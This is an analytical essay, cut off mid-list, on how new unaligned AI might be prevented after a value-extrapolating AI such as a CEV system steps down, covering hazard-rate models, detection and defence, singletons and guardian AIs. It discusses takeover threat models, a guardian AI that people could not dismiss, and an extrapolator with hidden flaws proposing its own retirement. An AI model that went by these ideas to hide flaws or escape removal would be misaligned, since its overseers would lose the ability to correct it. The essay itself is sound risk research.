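# Preventing new unaligned AI after a value-extrapolating AI steps down

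## Why the danger can return when a value-extrapolating AI steps down

A value-extrapolating AI is a hypothetical system that acts on an estimate of what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected longer. Its proponents hope to avoid the problem that programmers who give a very powerful AI a fixed list of goals will probably leave something out, and may get no chance to correct the list. But an AI that follows people's considered wishes may find that they do not want to live under it permanently, in which case it would step down. An unaligned AI, in this report, is one that could take control of the world and whose goals are not those of the people it affects. The value-extrapolating AI would presumably prevent anyone else from building one while it ran, but somebody could do so after it stepped down.

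### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) set out the best-known version of the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, while working at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). His opening example has two boxes, A and B, with a diamond in box B. Fred wants the diamond, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

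Extrapolating Fred's wishes is easy when he lacks only one fact. It is harder if he comes from a remote tribe and the question is what code a superintelligent AI should run. He would need years of study, and would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. By the time he could answer, he might have become someone his present self would not recognize. Yudkowsky therefore graded extrapolations by "distance", which runs from conclusions Fred would accept immediately to conclusions he would find incomprehensible. He also used "spread" for how unpredictable the result is and "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself.

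Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to all living humans together. The AI estimates what they would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be and had grown up further in each other's company, and it acts where those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The first draft of the rules also made it easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring something about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, would want to stop an AI that turns people into paperclips, while they might never agree on pizza toppings. Protection against unaligned AI is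 therefore about the firmest instruction we could expect a CEV system to arrive at, but that protection may lapse when the system retires.

Yudkowsky proposed CEV as an initial dynamic rather than a permanent government. This first version of the extrapolating process has to be just good enough to find out "what solution we want", which might be another superintelligence, a legislative procedure, or a constitution. If extrapolation shows that people would not want their extrapolated wishes carried out at all, the system replaces itself with something they would prefer or "undergoes an orderly shutdown". He regarded this exit as part of the system working correctly and thought it needed no special clause.

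Two other passages point the same way. A correspondent asked why humanity should accept a rescue from outside when it could improve itself, and Yudkowsky answered that people might live within CEV "not forever, but to give humanity a breathing space to grow up". He also expected a gradual change to direct voting. The AI has to estimate what people would want only because their actual decisions fall short of it; as people become wiser and better informed the gap narrows, and eventually their votes can do the job. (A Fred who has learned to look inside the boxes does not need anyone to guess for him.)

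None of this settles who would stop the next unaligned AI. The closest thing to an answer is a guess that the successor system would have a built-in Bill of Rights against the worst outcomes, perhaps binding on every later system, but that would help only if someone could enforce it.

### Three ways to step down

A value-extrapolating AI in power can notice a dangerous project, stop it, and revise its own rules when it has made a mistake. How much of this ability remains afterward depends on how the AI steps down.

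A full shutdown ends everything the AI does, including its ability to reconsider. If the decision to shut down was wrong, no system remains that could find the error unless people rebuild one. Shutdown may also result from failure. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop visibly and safely if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. Under the checking procedure proposed on Arbital, the AI shuts down safely if two successive extrapolations fail the check, and people then think again. "Safe" here means that the AI itself does no harm while shutting down. Yudkowsky correctly remarked that calling off the project before the final launch leaves humanity no worse off than before, but it also leaves humanity in a situation where he expected unaligned AI to kill everyone.

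When a value-extrapolating AI is replaced, its authority passes to successors, who may be ordinary people, enhanced humans, uploaded minds (minds that run on computers) or institutions. These successors could have far less ability than the AI to detect and stop threats. For example, a constitution can authorise a government to raid a hidden data centre without giving it any means of finding the site. Direct voting is the clearest case, because voters take over all of the AI's authority but none of this ability. If the successor is another superintelligence with a similar remit, the danger may hardly return, but people who wanted to govern themselves would have gained little.

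An AI reduced to a narrow role loses its wide discretion and keeps only one or a few jobs. Yudkowsky sketched something like this when he imagined a set of background rules that would work like laws of nature, be few enough for people to learn, and leave individual lives alone. Elsewhere he guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" from CEV and would prefer to do the rest of humanity's work themselves. The extreme case would be a residual guardian, left running only to stop new unaligned AI. It would keep the one power that matters most for this danger, but it would also remain a very strong system that people might be unable to dismiss. It is an open question whether people need such a guardian, or a singleton (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top). Yudkowsky deliberately kept his background rules out of the initial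 dynamic because he thought they were guesses and would be hard to remove once built in.

### What remains after the AI has gone

After one group builds an AI with good values, others are still able to build one with bad values. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that if one team has built a superintelligent AI and successfully confined it, other teams are probably not far behind and may be less cautious. A retired AI, like a confined one, cannot restrain other teams. Those teams may have been idle for decades under the AI's supervision, but they or their students could start again.

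They might also find the work easier than before. Yudkowsky listed several ways to build an AI that wipes out humanity, and most of them require little understanding. A team can try designs until something works, let an evolutionary process select them, or make up for missing insight with more computing power. Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards more computing power for the same money, therefore "keeps lowering the bar" for the careless. He added that more computing power does not help at all with making an AI friendly. If he was right about that, each year of cheaper hardware favours careless teams over those trying to build a friendly AI.

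Suppose, for illustration, that the AI governs for thirty years and the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years. The price would fall by a factor of about 33,000, so computing that cost $10 billion at the start would cost about $300,000 at the end. Real prices may well fall more slowly, and an AI in power could hold hardware back. Still, unless somebody prevents it, unaligned AI will keep getting easier to build while the value-extrapolating AI governs.

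The people who build a new unaligned AI don't have to be malicious. Yudkowsky worried less about terrorists than about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital, because he thought they were far more likely to build one first. He thought any particular amateur was unlikely to succeed but that there were many amateurs, and even a small yearly chance of success adds up if the attempts never end. Successors who screened only for bad intentions would miss most of the people he worried about.

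A superintelligence that has spent years carrying out people's wishes will probably have improved chips, automated factories and advanced the theory of intelligence, and parts of its code may survive after it steps down. Somebody could use these to build a new AI much faster than the first builders did, perhaps by changing the goals of an old copy. People might also understand alignment far better by then than anyone does now, which would make careless projects rarer and easier to recognise. But even if there is a reliable method for building an aligned AI, some people may not use it.

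Arbital recommends CEV for a project's second AI. The first should be a "Task AGI", a general AI built for limited jobs, which performs some relatively simple act that ends the immediate danger. CEV is then what people have agreed to try next. On this plan, the first AI's act is already holding the danger back before the CEV system runs, and might continue to do so after that system retires. The retirement changes less if the first AI left a lasting safeguard, but if it only disabled the rival projects of its time, the effect may have worn off long before then.

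### Would a good extrapolator retire only when it was safe?

An obvious reply is that the AI will step down only when the danger has passed, so its stepping down is evidence of safety. People do not want an unaligned AI to kill them, and would want it even less if they knew more. An AI that extrapolates their wishes well will take this into account, and it can foresee rival projects better than any human.

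The design gives this reply considerable support. Yudkowsky intended CEV to search for unforeseen consequences and to change the rules now if people would predictably scream later. If people knew that an AI was extrapolating correctly, its retirement would probably be strong evidence that the danger was small or that people, on reflection, had accepted it. But people may not know that the AI is extrapolating correctly, and even if they do, they can't tell from its retirement alone whether the danger is small or accepted.

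Yudkowsky conceded that CEV might be hard to get right and that some of the problems he was still working on might be impossible or ill-defined. *Superintelligence 14*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the thesis that value is fragile, meaning that a very nearly right specification may be almost worthless, like a phone number with one wrong digit. The guide notes that how far this holds is controversial.

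Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw of this kind, which Arbital records. Bostrom had suggested a parliamentary model, in which delegates for different views bargain over a decision. In its original form, if the delegates fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If every other dictator would create heaven, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the majority, slightly worse than nothing. The majority would therefore give up nearly everything to avoid the lottery, and the 1% could dictate the future. If an AI had this defect, the 1% could also dictate when it retires and what comes next. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on the Arbital page and said he might not be smart enough to catch such flaws reliably. He added that CEV was probably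 not a good move for present-day humans to attempt, even with a long time to deliberate.

Whether to retire is also a harder question than most, even for a well-built extrapolating AI. Whether retiring is safe depends on what the successors do over a very long time, and Yudkowsky thought that nobody could predict humanity perfectly in advance, however much computing power they had. He also had not settled how to keep the prediction from becoming circular when the AI's own output is one of the main forces shaping the future it is trying to predict, and its departure would be a very large output. A running AI can correct its other mistakes later, but it cannot correct a mistaken decision to retire after a full shutdown.

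Even if the AI correctly extrapolates what people would want, they might want self-rule enough to run some risk for it. Yudkowsky considered the future lost if machines kept humans from harm but cared nothing for their liberty. A well-informed humanity could accept a 1% chance of catastrophe to avoid that. The AI would then be right to step down, but the 1% risk would remain. Yudkowsky also guessed that CEV would select an option that is good enough across the range of likely wishes, even if it is not the best choice for any actual person. In one of his illustrations, the AI is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to a proposition. If the proposition were that the AI should retire, about a fifth of humanity would bear a risk that they would not agree to even on reflection. People not yet born would also bear that risk, although CEV extrapolates only the wishes of people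 now alive.

A person who has to approve the retirement cannot tell from the AI's decision whether the AI is sound, because one with a hidden flaw might propose to leave in the same words. Yudkowsky's general rule was that people should trust nothing until they have seen that it works better than they do. But he also suspected that a CEV system would harm people if it argued with them or displayed its reasoning, so the person checking may get a verdict without reasons. Instinct is a poor substitute for those reasons. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would have recoiled from much that later generations count as progress, and in an Arbital example, ancient Greeks reject a future because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. A checker with unlimited discretion might also replace everyone else's wishes with their own, which is one reason both texts consider a judge who can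 say only yes or no.

Narrower criteria, fixed in advance, avoid much of this. Whether a small group could still build a dangerous AI, how long it would take, who would notice and what they could do about it are mostly questions of fact, and the checker can answer them without having to like the future. The criteria have to be set before the checker gives its verdict. Arbital warns that a project which keeps redefining CEV until some version passes will probably end up with the first version whose remaining flaws are all hidden. The same would apply to a retirement plan if its designers kept revising it until the checker ran out of objections. Refusing can also be risky, because if the checker doubts the AI's values, a refusal leaves that same AI in power.

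## Working out how much recurring risk can be accepted

Anyone who fixes the criteria for retirement in advance has to decide how much risk is too much, and a small yearly risk may become very large over centuries. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave an early version of this argument while discussing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as uploaded minds in independent, peaceful computer communities called polises. Yudkowsky doubted that such a world could last. Suppose each new AI that surpasses human intelligence founds its own polis, so that everybody can choose the values to live under. Most of these AIs will be good, and a few will be evil but keep to themselves. Sooner or later one will be an aggressor, and it will swallow up everyone not behind the defences of an existing superintelligence. He compared this with turning over a deck of cards until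 the ace of spades comes up.

The comparison slightly overstates the case. Turning over a real deck reveals the ace of spades by the fifty-second card at the latest, but new AI projects are more like drawing a card, putting it back and shuffling. The chance of at least one ace of spades in 52 such draws is about 64%, and it approaches 100% as the draws continue. The risk from AI projects would build up this way only if the odds stayed roughly the same for each project, and projects might become safer over time. Yudkowsky treated the danger as a question of fact. His remedy was a "Sysop", a single AI acting as the operating system of the solar system, and he accepted that there would be no case for it if neither this danger nor that of a polis that tortures its inhabitants was real.

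### Turning a yearly rate into a total

The hazard rate is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of no catastrophe during the period is e^(−H). At a constant 1% a year, H reaches 1 after a century, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. If the rate starts at 1% a year but halves every ten years, H never exceeds about 0.144 (0.01 × 10 / ln 2), so the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is about 13%.

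*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states the general condition that a civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if H stays finite. H can grow without limit even if the rate keeps falling. This happens if the rate falls towards a floor above zero. It also happens if the rate falls in proportion to 1/t, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit.

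| Yearly risk | Catastrophe within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% at first, 1/2% after 10 years, 1/3% after 20, and so on | 21% | 37% | 100% |
| 1% at first, halving every 10 years | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Constant 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential security" for a state in which the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential "is low and stays low". According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*, the yearly risk must either trend downwards indefinitely or be extremely low and roughly stable. A downward trend is too weak a condition, since the rate in the second row of the table falls forever and the catastrophe still happens. An extremely low, stable risk only postpones the catastrophe, though perhaps for so long that it hardly matters. Trammell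 and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural catastrophes is below one in 870,000 per year. If new AI posed a stable risk of one in 870,000 per year, it would add about a 1% chance of catastrophe every 8,700 years. That seems a sensible level at which to stop reducing the risk, because people have always lived with natural risks and could not get rid of all of them anyway.

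Most plans will not come near that figure, so the checker needs a limit on the total risk people are willing to run over a given period. A limit of 1% over a thousand years allows a constant risk of 0.001% a year. If the limit is 1% over all time, any constant risk would eventually exceed it, so the yearly risk has to fall. It could start at 0.07% and halve every ten years, or start at 0.014% and halve every fifty. The total depends on the starting rate multiplied by the halving time, so a plan whose risk halves twice as fast can start at twice the rate.

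### Attempts, detection and defence

To estimate the hazard rate after the AI steps down, we can break it into three factors:

yearly risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt escapes detection × chance that defence then fails

In this model, an attempt is a serious project that would produce an unaligned AI if nobody interfered. The model assumes that the successors stop every attempt they detect in time, so defence against a completed AI matters only for attempts they miss or detect too late.

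Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is one attempt every two years, detection misses 5% of attempts, and defence fails against 10% of the missed ones. The yearly risk is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0025, or 0.25%, and the cumulative risk over 200 years is about 39%. These safeguards stop 99.5% of attempts, which most security agencies would probably consider an excellent record. To meet a budget of 1% over a thousand years at the same rate of attempts, they would have to let through only 1/250 as many, for example by missing 0.2% of attempts and failing against 1% of those.

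Because the factors multiply, dividing any one by ten divides the risk by ten. The successors can therefore start with whichever factor is easiest to reduce. Two mediocre safeguards can together reduce the risk as much as one excellent safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

That advantage shrinks if the safeguards tend to fail together. The 10% in the model has to be the chance that defence fails against the attempts that detection missed. A team that can hide a data centre for years is probably more capable than most and may well have studied the defences. A single event could also disable both safeguards, which engineers call common-cause failure. The cause might be a civil war, a corrupt official with access to both, or a flaw in software that the retired AI wrote for the whole system.

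If detection and defence fail together in 1% of attempts, this adds 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5% a year, and triples the yearly risk to about 0.75%. Over 200 years, the total risk rises from 39% to about 78%. An engineer who tested each safeguard separately might hardly notice the change, because the share of attempts that detection misses would rise only from 5% to about 6%.

Improving each safeguard on its own then achieves little. If the successors halve both of the ordinary failure rates, the yearly risk falls only from 0.75% to 0.56%, whereas halving the shared failures brings it to 0.50%. A third safeguard helps with the shared failures only if it still works when a shared cause disables the other two. A value-extrapolating AI would have a reason to design everything itself, since it would do each part better than people could, but then one mistake in its reasoning could affect every part. Having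 people build one of the safeguards by a different method might be safer even if that safeguard were worse.

### Whether a time of perils ends

All of this treats the yearly risk as constant, and at 0.25% a year catastrophe is certain in the long run. Many people who worry about existential risk expect the rate to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to limit that power. If it survives this period, it becomes fairly safe.

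The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, calculates how much depends on this hypothesis. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries if r is 20% and nearly a thousand if r is 0.1%. Eliminating all risk for the next N centuries adds only N centuries to this value, because the old risk returns afterwards. On this model, a ban on dangerous AI that lapsed three hundred years after the retirement would add only three hundred years.

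Thorstad then lets the risk drop after a perilous period. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards, and this century's risk can be cut by a tenth, to 18%. If the perils last two centuries, the cut is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If they last twenty centuries, it is worth less than half a century, because humanity would have only about a 1% chance of getting through them. If the later risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, even the two-century case is worth only 1.6 centuries. So the cut is worth a lot only if the perils are short and the later risk is very low, and Thorstad does not think anyone has given good reasons to expect both.

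Thorstad considers the hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by uniting and so caring about everybody's survival rather than just one nation's. But several nations each contain at least 5% of the world's population, so he reckons that unity would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to decision-makers, which is far less than the hypothesis needs. He also doubts that settling other planets would help soon enough. Settlements would protect against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would hardly be an obstacle to a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth. People spread over many light years might have years of warning, but spreading that far would take many millennia.

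Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks, saying that discussing it would take more space than a paper allows. A value-extrapolating AI in power would be such an authority. The perils may well be over while it governs, but its retirement removes what ended them. His doubts about wisdom and settlement then apply to the successors, although perhaps with less force, because people who have lived for decades under such an AI might be much wiser than the people he has in mind and could have settled much further away.

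Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the most developed argument that the hazard rate will fall without a guardian. In their model, the rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. People give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protective measures or by not using risky technologies. While people are poor, extra consumption matters a lot to them, so a planner who balances consumption against safety sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich, extra consumption adds little and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution and income.

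H stays finite in this model only if γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes, is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls like 1/t, which is too slow. The model also requires that a society can lower the risk by holding consumption fixed and spending all its additional wealth on safety. If it can't, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

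The hazard rate may also fall slowly. In the paper's illustrative simulation, the rate is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall about 25 years from now, and the probability of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. With the same parameters, the paper's long-run formula has the rate falling by 0.4% a year, so it halves about every 170 years. If the 0.25% rate from the three-factor model fell at that pace from the day the AI stepped down, the probability of the catastrophe would still be about 46%. So even if the argument is right, the successors would need a much lower starting rate or a much faster fall.

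The argument also assumes a planner who makes the best decision for everyone. Thorstad objected to an earlier version that safety is a global public good, so each nation would rather leave it to others, and that short election cycles and cognitive biases make the problem worse. (He also objected that the earlier version blamed consumption for the risk when technology was the likelier cause. The 2024 model makes technology a cause, and its authors think it withstands his criticism.) Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that the risk from advanced AI depends on market structure and institutions as well as technical matters. Rich successors might be willing to pay for safety and still fail to do so if each waits for the others. Fixing the safety budget as a share of output would not solve this either. Aschenbrenner's original *Existential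 Risk and Growth* points out that a constant share keeps the risk constant only in the special case where the size of the economy has no effect on it.

Halting AI research when the AI retires would stop what *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calls step hazard, which arises from advancing to a new capability, but not state hazard, which continues for as long as a given capability exists. Drawing from Yudkowsky's deck can be a state hazard, because each new AI is another draw and people can keep building them without any new advance. If anyone can already build a dangerous AI with existing chips and published methods, attempts will continue even if technology stands still. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, permanent stagnation at any level of technology makes catastrophe certain. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically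 positive.

In the same model, a sudden jump in technology removes the risk from the levels it skips, because people spend no time at them. An AI that keeps people safe while technology passes through the dangerous levels would have much the same effect, and it might retire once technology reaches a level where the risk is lower. But safeguards and dangerous technology may improve at different speeds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures reduce the hazard rate like 1/t² while technology raises it like t^k. If k is 0.5, the hazard rate falls like 1/t^1.5 and the total hazard over all time is finite. If k is 1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but only like 1/t^0.5, so the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Successors who saw the risk falling each year could easily conclude, wrongly, that they were safe.

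### Linked attempts, guessed numbers and the price of self-rule

In practice, a failed attempt can change the next one's chance of success. It may alert the successors, who then close the gap it used. If the first attempt has the model's 0.5% chance of success and each failure reduces the next attempt's chance by a tenth, the chances add up to at most 0.005 / 0.1, or 5%, however many attempts follow. But builders also learn from failures. If each failure instead raises the next team's chance by 1% of its previous value, the risk over 200 years is about 57% instead of 39%. Attempts may also come in waves after a discovery, and a wave could overwhelm safeguards that would have coped with the same number of attempts spread over decades.

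The repeated-draw argument doesn't require the attempts to be independent. It depends on whether the chances of disaster on each attempt, given that no earlier attempt caused one, add up to a finite sum. Somebody who rejects the argument because attempts influence each other has to show that this influence lowers the chances fast enough to keep the sum finite.

The complaint that the numbers are guesses is harder to answer. If each of the three factors could be three times higher or lower than supposed, the yearly risk could be anywhere from 0.009% to 6.75%, and the risk over 200 years anywhere from 2% to near certainty. More elaborate models have the same weakness. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives the productivity of safety research as 0.086116 per month, but derives that figure from a judgment about the overall risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*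 (2026) includes two versions in which danger continues after AI development is complete, one starting at the full level reached at the end of development and the other at about 7% of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tries different formulas for how the risk grows with the economy, including one with an upper limit. These choices greatly affect the risk over a century, though any rate that stays above a fixed positive level makes catastrophe virtually certain in the long run.

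Uncertainty about the safeguards also matters, because using the average annual risk overstates the long-run risk. Suppose people think the safeguards are equally likely to be nearly perfect or to allow a 0.5% risk each year. The average is 0.25%, as before, but the risk over 200 years is about 32% instead of 39%, and the risk over all time is about 50% instead of 100%. The chance of a long future is then roughly the chance that the safeguards are nearly perfect. Finding out whether they are is worth more than refining the average, and a staged withdrawal might provide some of the evidence.

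Planners can use the model to rule out plans whose risk stays far too high even on generous assumptions, and to find which assumption a plan depends on most, but they cannot use it to certify a retirement plan's risk to within a percentage point. *An Anthology of Global Risk* urges researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and to make judgments about existential risk more democratic. For a retirement plan, that would mean publishing all three factors with their ranges, so that people who disagree can substitute their own estimates.

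People who would accept some risk for self-rule can also argue that keeping the AI in power is risky. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* summarises Ord's "world in chains", in which a global regime maintains control forever through surveillance and indoctrination. Ord counts this as a loss similar to extinction. If keeping the AI in power had a 10% chance of leading to such a world, retiring it at a total risk of 5% would be safer, even for someone who placed no separate value on liberty. If the total risk of retiring it were 39%, that choice would make sense only for someone who valued liberty very highly.

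Accepting a constant yearly risk for the sake of self-rule is strange, because the catastrophe would end self-rule too. At 0.25% a year, self-rule would last about 400 years on average, or about 134 years with common-cause failures included. Somebody might still prefer four centuries of self-rule to endless guardianship, although most of the harm would fall on people not yet born.

Refusing every risk would also be a mistake. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that people who find all existential risks equally unacceptable may prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, with an alleged 5% chance of escaping, to a certain 20% risk. The first option is more than four times as dangerous. It is better to compare the AI retiring now with the AI retiring later. If ten more years under the AI would halve the starting rate without slowing its later fall, they would also halve H, and people could then decide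 whether that was worth giving up ten years of self-rule.

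## Deciding whether any guardian or common authority must remain

After the value-extrapolating AI steps down, how many attempts to build an unaligned AI succeed will depend largely on who can still stop them. A common argument holds that a single agency must be able to do so everywhere. If one builder anywhere can endanger everyone, the argument goes, something must restrain every builder, so there must be one agency that can restrain them all (a singleton).

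The last step does not follow, because every builder could have somebody to restrain them without one agency restraining them all. Each government might police its own territory, for example. But governments can build AI too, and a government that has decided to do so will not stop itself. Another power has to be able to stop it, and something has to restrain that power in turn. So the argument supports having either a top authority that nobody can restrain or a working system in which powers restrain one another.

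Separate policing also has to work everywhere at once. Suppose each of 200 governments has a 99.9% chance of keeping its territory free of dangerous projects for a century. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is still about 18%. Governments that inspect and help one another would do better, but they would already be partway to a common authority.

The first step is also open to doubt, because it assumes that one finished unaligned AI could defeat everyone else. If the successors could reliably defend themselves against such an AI, they would not need to restrain every builder.

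### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency at the top of a singleton must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. To form a singleton, successors who have settled other planets would therefore need an authority that covers those planets too.

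Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly notice it. It need not be an organisation. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom would count them together as one agency.

He would also count a moral code that everyone follows, provided it is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's actions. The code might tell people to treat fellow followers better than other people. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on each other, everyone else has a selfish reason to adopt it too.

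A value-extrapolating AI that governs the world is a singleton, but the singleton doesn't have to end when the AI retires, because a republic or a code could take the AI's place. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The successors would want to keep that ability, and they may not need an AI to do so.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

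In 2019 Bostrom extended the argument to technology in general. His hypothesis, which Nielsen (2023) quotes in full in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. The EA Forum entry on the hypothesis traces an early version to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

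Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make, so that one person after another would use them. He doubts that people could escape this by giving up technology altogether, since stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. He also thinks that changing people's motives would not help much, because one person would be enough to destroy civilisation. He guesses that halving the number of people who want to do so would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. He concludes that general protection requires both extremely effective policing within states, which he illustrates with a scheme for constant surveillance, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

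Unaligned AI fits this pattern, except that its builders don't need destructive motives. Yudkowsky worried about well-intentioned researchers, who would expect their AI to work. The threat of punishment may not deter a team that expects to be famous for curing cancer, and a campaign to make people kinder would not stop that team either.

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. According to a bibliographic summary of *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns of the disadvantages of relying too much on governance. Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that civilisation is extremely unlikely to discover anything that would make its end nearly inevitable, even without stronger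 government. He thinks there are many positions between the two.

Nielsen also gives a reason not to take much comfort from a past without catastrophe. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Anyone who understood the chemistry could set the whole surface alight by making a little oxygen and a strong spark. The planet would have been vulnerable all along, and its inhabitants would have had no warning.

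People who have lived for decades under a value-extrapolating AI could be in a similar position, because a long period without a catastrophe would mostly show that the AI was good at preventing one. But the AI may know how vulnerable the world is, and it could make the world less vulnerable before stepping down. Nielsen points out that vulnerability depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems.

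Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not show that a world government is necessary. It requires only enough policing and coordination to prevent the catastrophe. Four arrangements might provide these or make them unnecessary.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | How it fails | Has the AI stepped down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common authority | One tyranny over everybody | One state or group builds an unaligned AI and nobody stops it in time | Yes |
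| Residual guardian | New unaligned AI wherever the guardian can see and act | Its goals are flawed or its role grows, and nobody can dismiss it | Only partly |
| Human world authority | Races between states, and safe havens for builders | Incompetence, corruption, civil war or tyranny | Yes |
| Shared code with mutual enforcement | Projects that others notice and are willing to stop | Secret cheating, or everybody waits for somebody else to act | Yes |

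### Leaving no common authority

Egan's *Diaspora* depicts a world of independent communities of uploaded minds with no common authority. Yudkowsky objected that the novel never explains why being free, immortal and rich made everybody peaceful. He noted that no existing shield could withstand a direct hit from a nuclear weapon, and he did not know whether attack or defence would have the advantage once technology had reached its limits.

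If attack has the advantage over defence, an aggressive AI can eventually take over its neighbours. The neighbours are safe when defence has the advantage, but Yudkowsky pointed out that one community could then become what he called a "hell polis", where the rulers create trillions of conscious victims and torture them, and nobody outside can break through the defences to help.

If defence had the advantage, a common authority would not be needed to prevent an unaligned AI from taking over the world, but it would still be needed to prevent hell polises. The planners should decide early whether the safeguards are meant to prevent both, because an authority that has to inspect how every community treats its members needs much wider powers than one that looks only for dangerous AI.

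A world with no common authority may also not last. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His reasons include the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states to nations and international bodies, and the possibility that one group will gain a decisive lead in AI. He admits that technology could also work against a singleton, since cryptography makes centralised control harder. If he is right, the successors may end up with a singleton anyway, and whoever wins a race could control it. He suggests that one created in advance could share the benefits more fairly. People who oppose a common authority because they fear tyranny therefore need some way to stop one state or company from getting far ahead.

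### Leaving a guardian in place

Yudkowsky's Sysop is a very powerful kind of guardian, an AI that would act as the solar system's operating system. He expected its reach to extend later to all of human space. Different communities could follow their own rules, but the Sysop would step in if someone tried to set up a place where they could create and abuse another mind. Otherwise it would interfere as little as possible. A person who disliked interference could do anything else with the matter they owned, but would get an "illegal operation" error if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house.

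Even this unobtrusive machine would have a lot to decide. Yudkowsky suggested giving each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system. Anyone who created a new citizen might have to provide that citizen with a minimum amount of computing power, so that people could not copy themselves into poverty. These rules may be good, but they amount to a property law and a limit on reproduction. A machine that enforced them would have the kind of control over territory that Bostrom includes in his definition of a singleton. A residual guardian would have to leave such matters to people, because otherwise the AI would have kept much of the government for itself.

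Yudkowsky did not think the AI's programmers should decide whether there would be a Sysop. He listed several claims that would count in favour of many independent civilisations instead. One was that nobody can trust any single entity with power. Another was that people who hate Sysops would be more frustrated by having one than the victims in hell polises would be without one. He called all the claims factual, but one was that imposing any single moral rule on everyone is morally unacceptable, which is surely a moral claim that forecasts alone will not settle.

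Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a more limited guardian. He wanted it to hold back the Singularity, a transformation of the world by AI far more intelligent than people, until humanity had worked out how to make it go well. His AI Nanny would have roughly these features:

- It is somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes.
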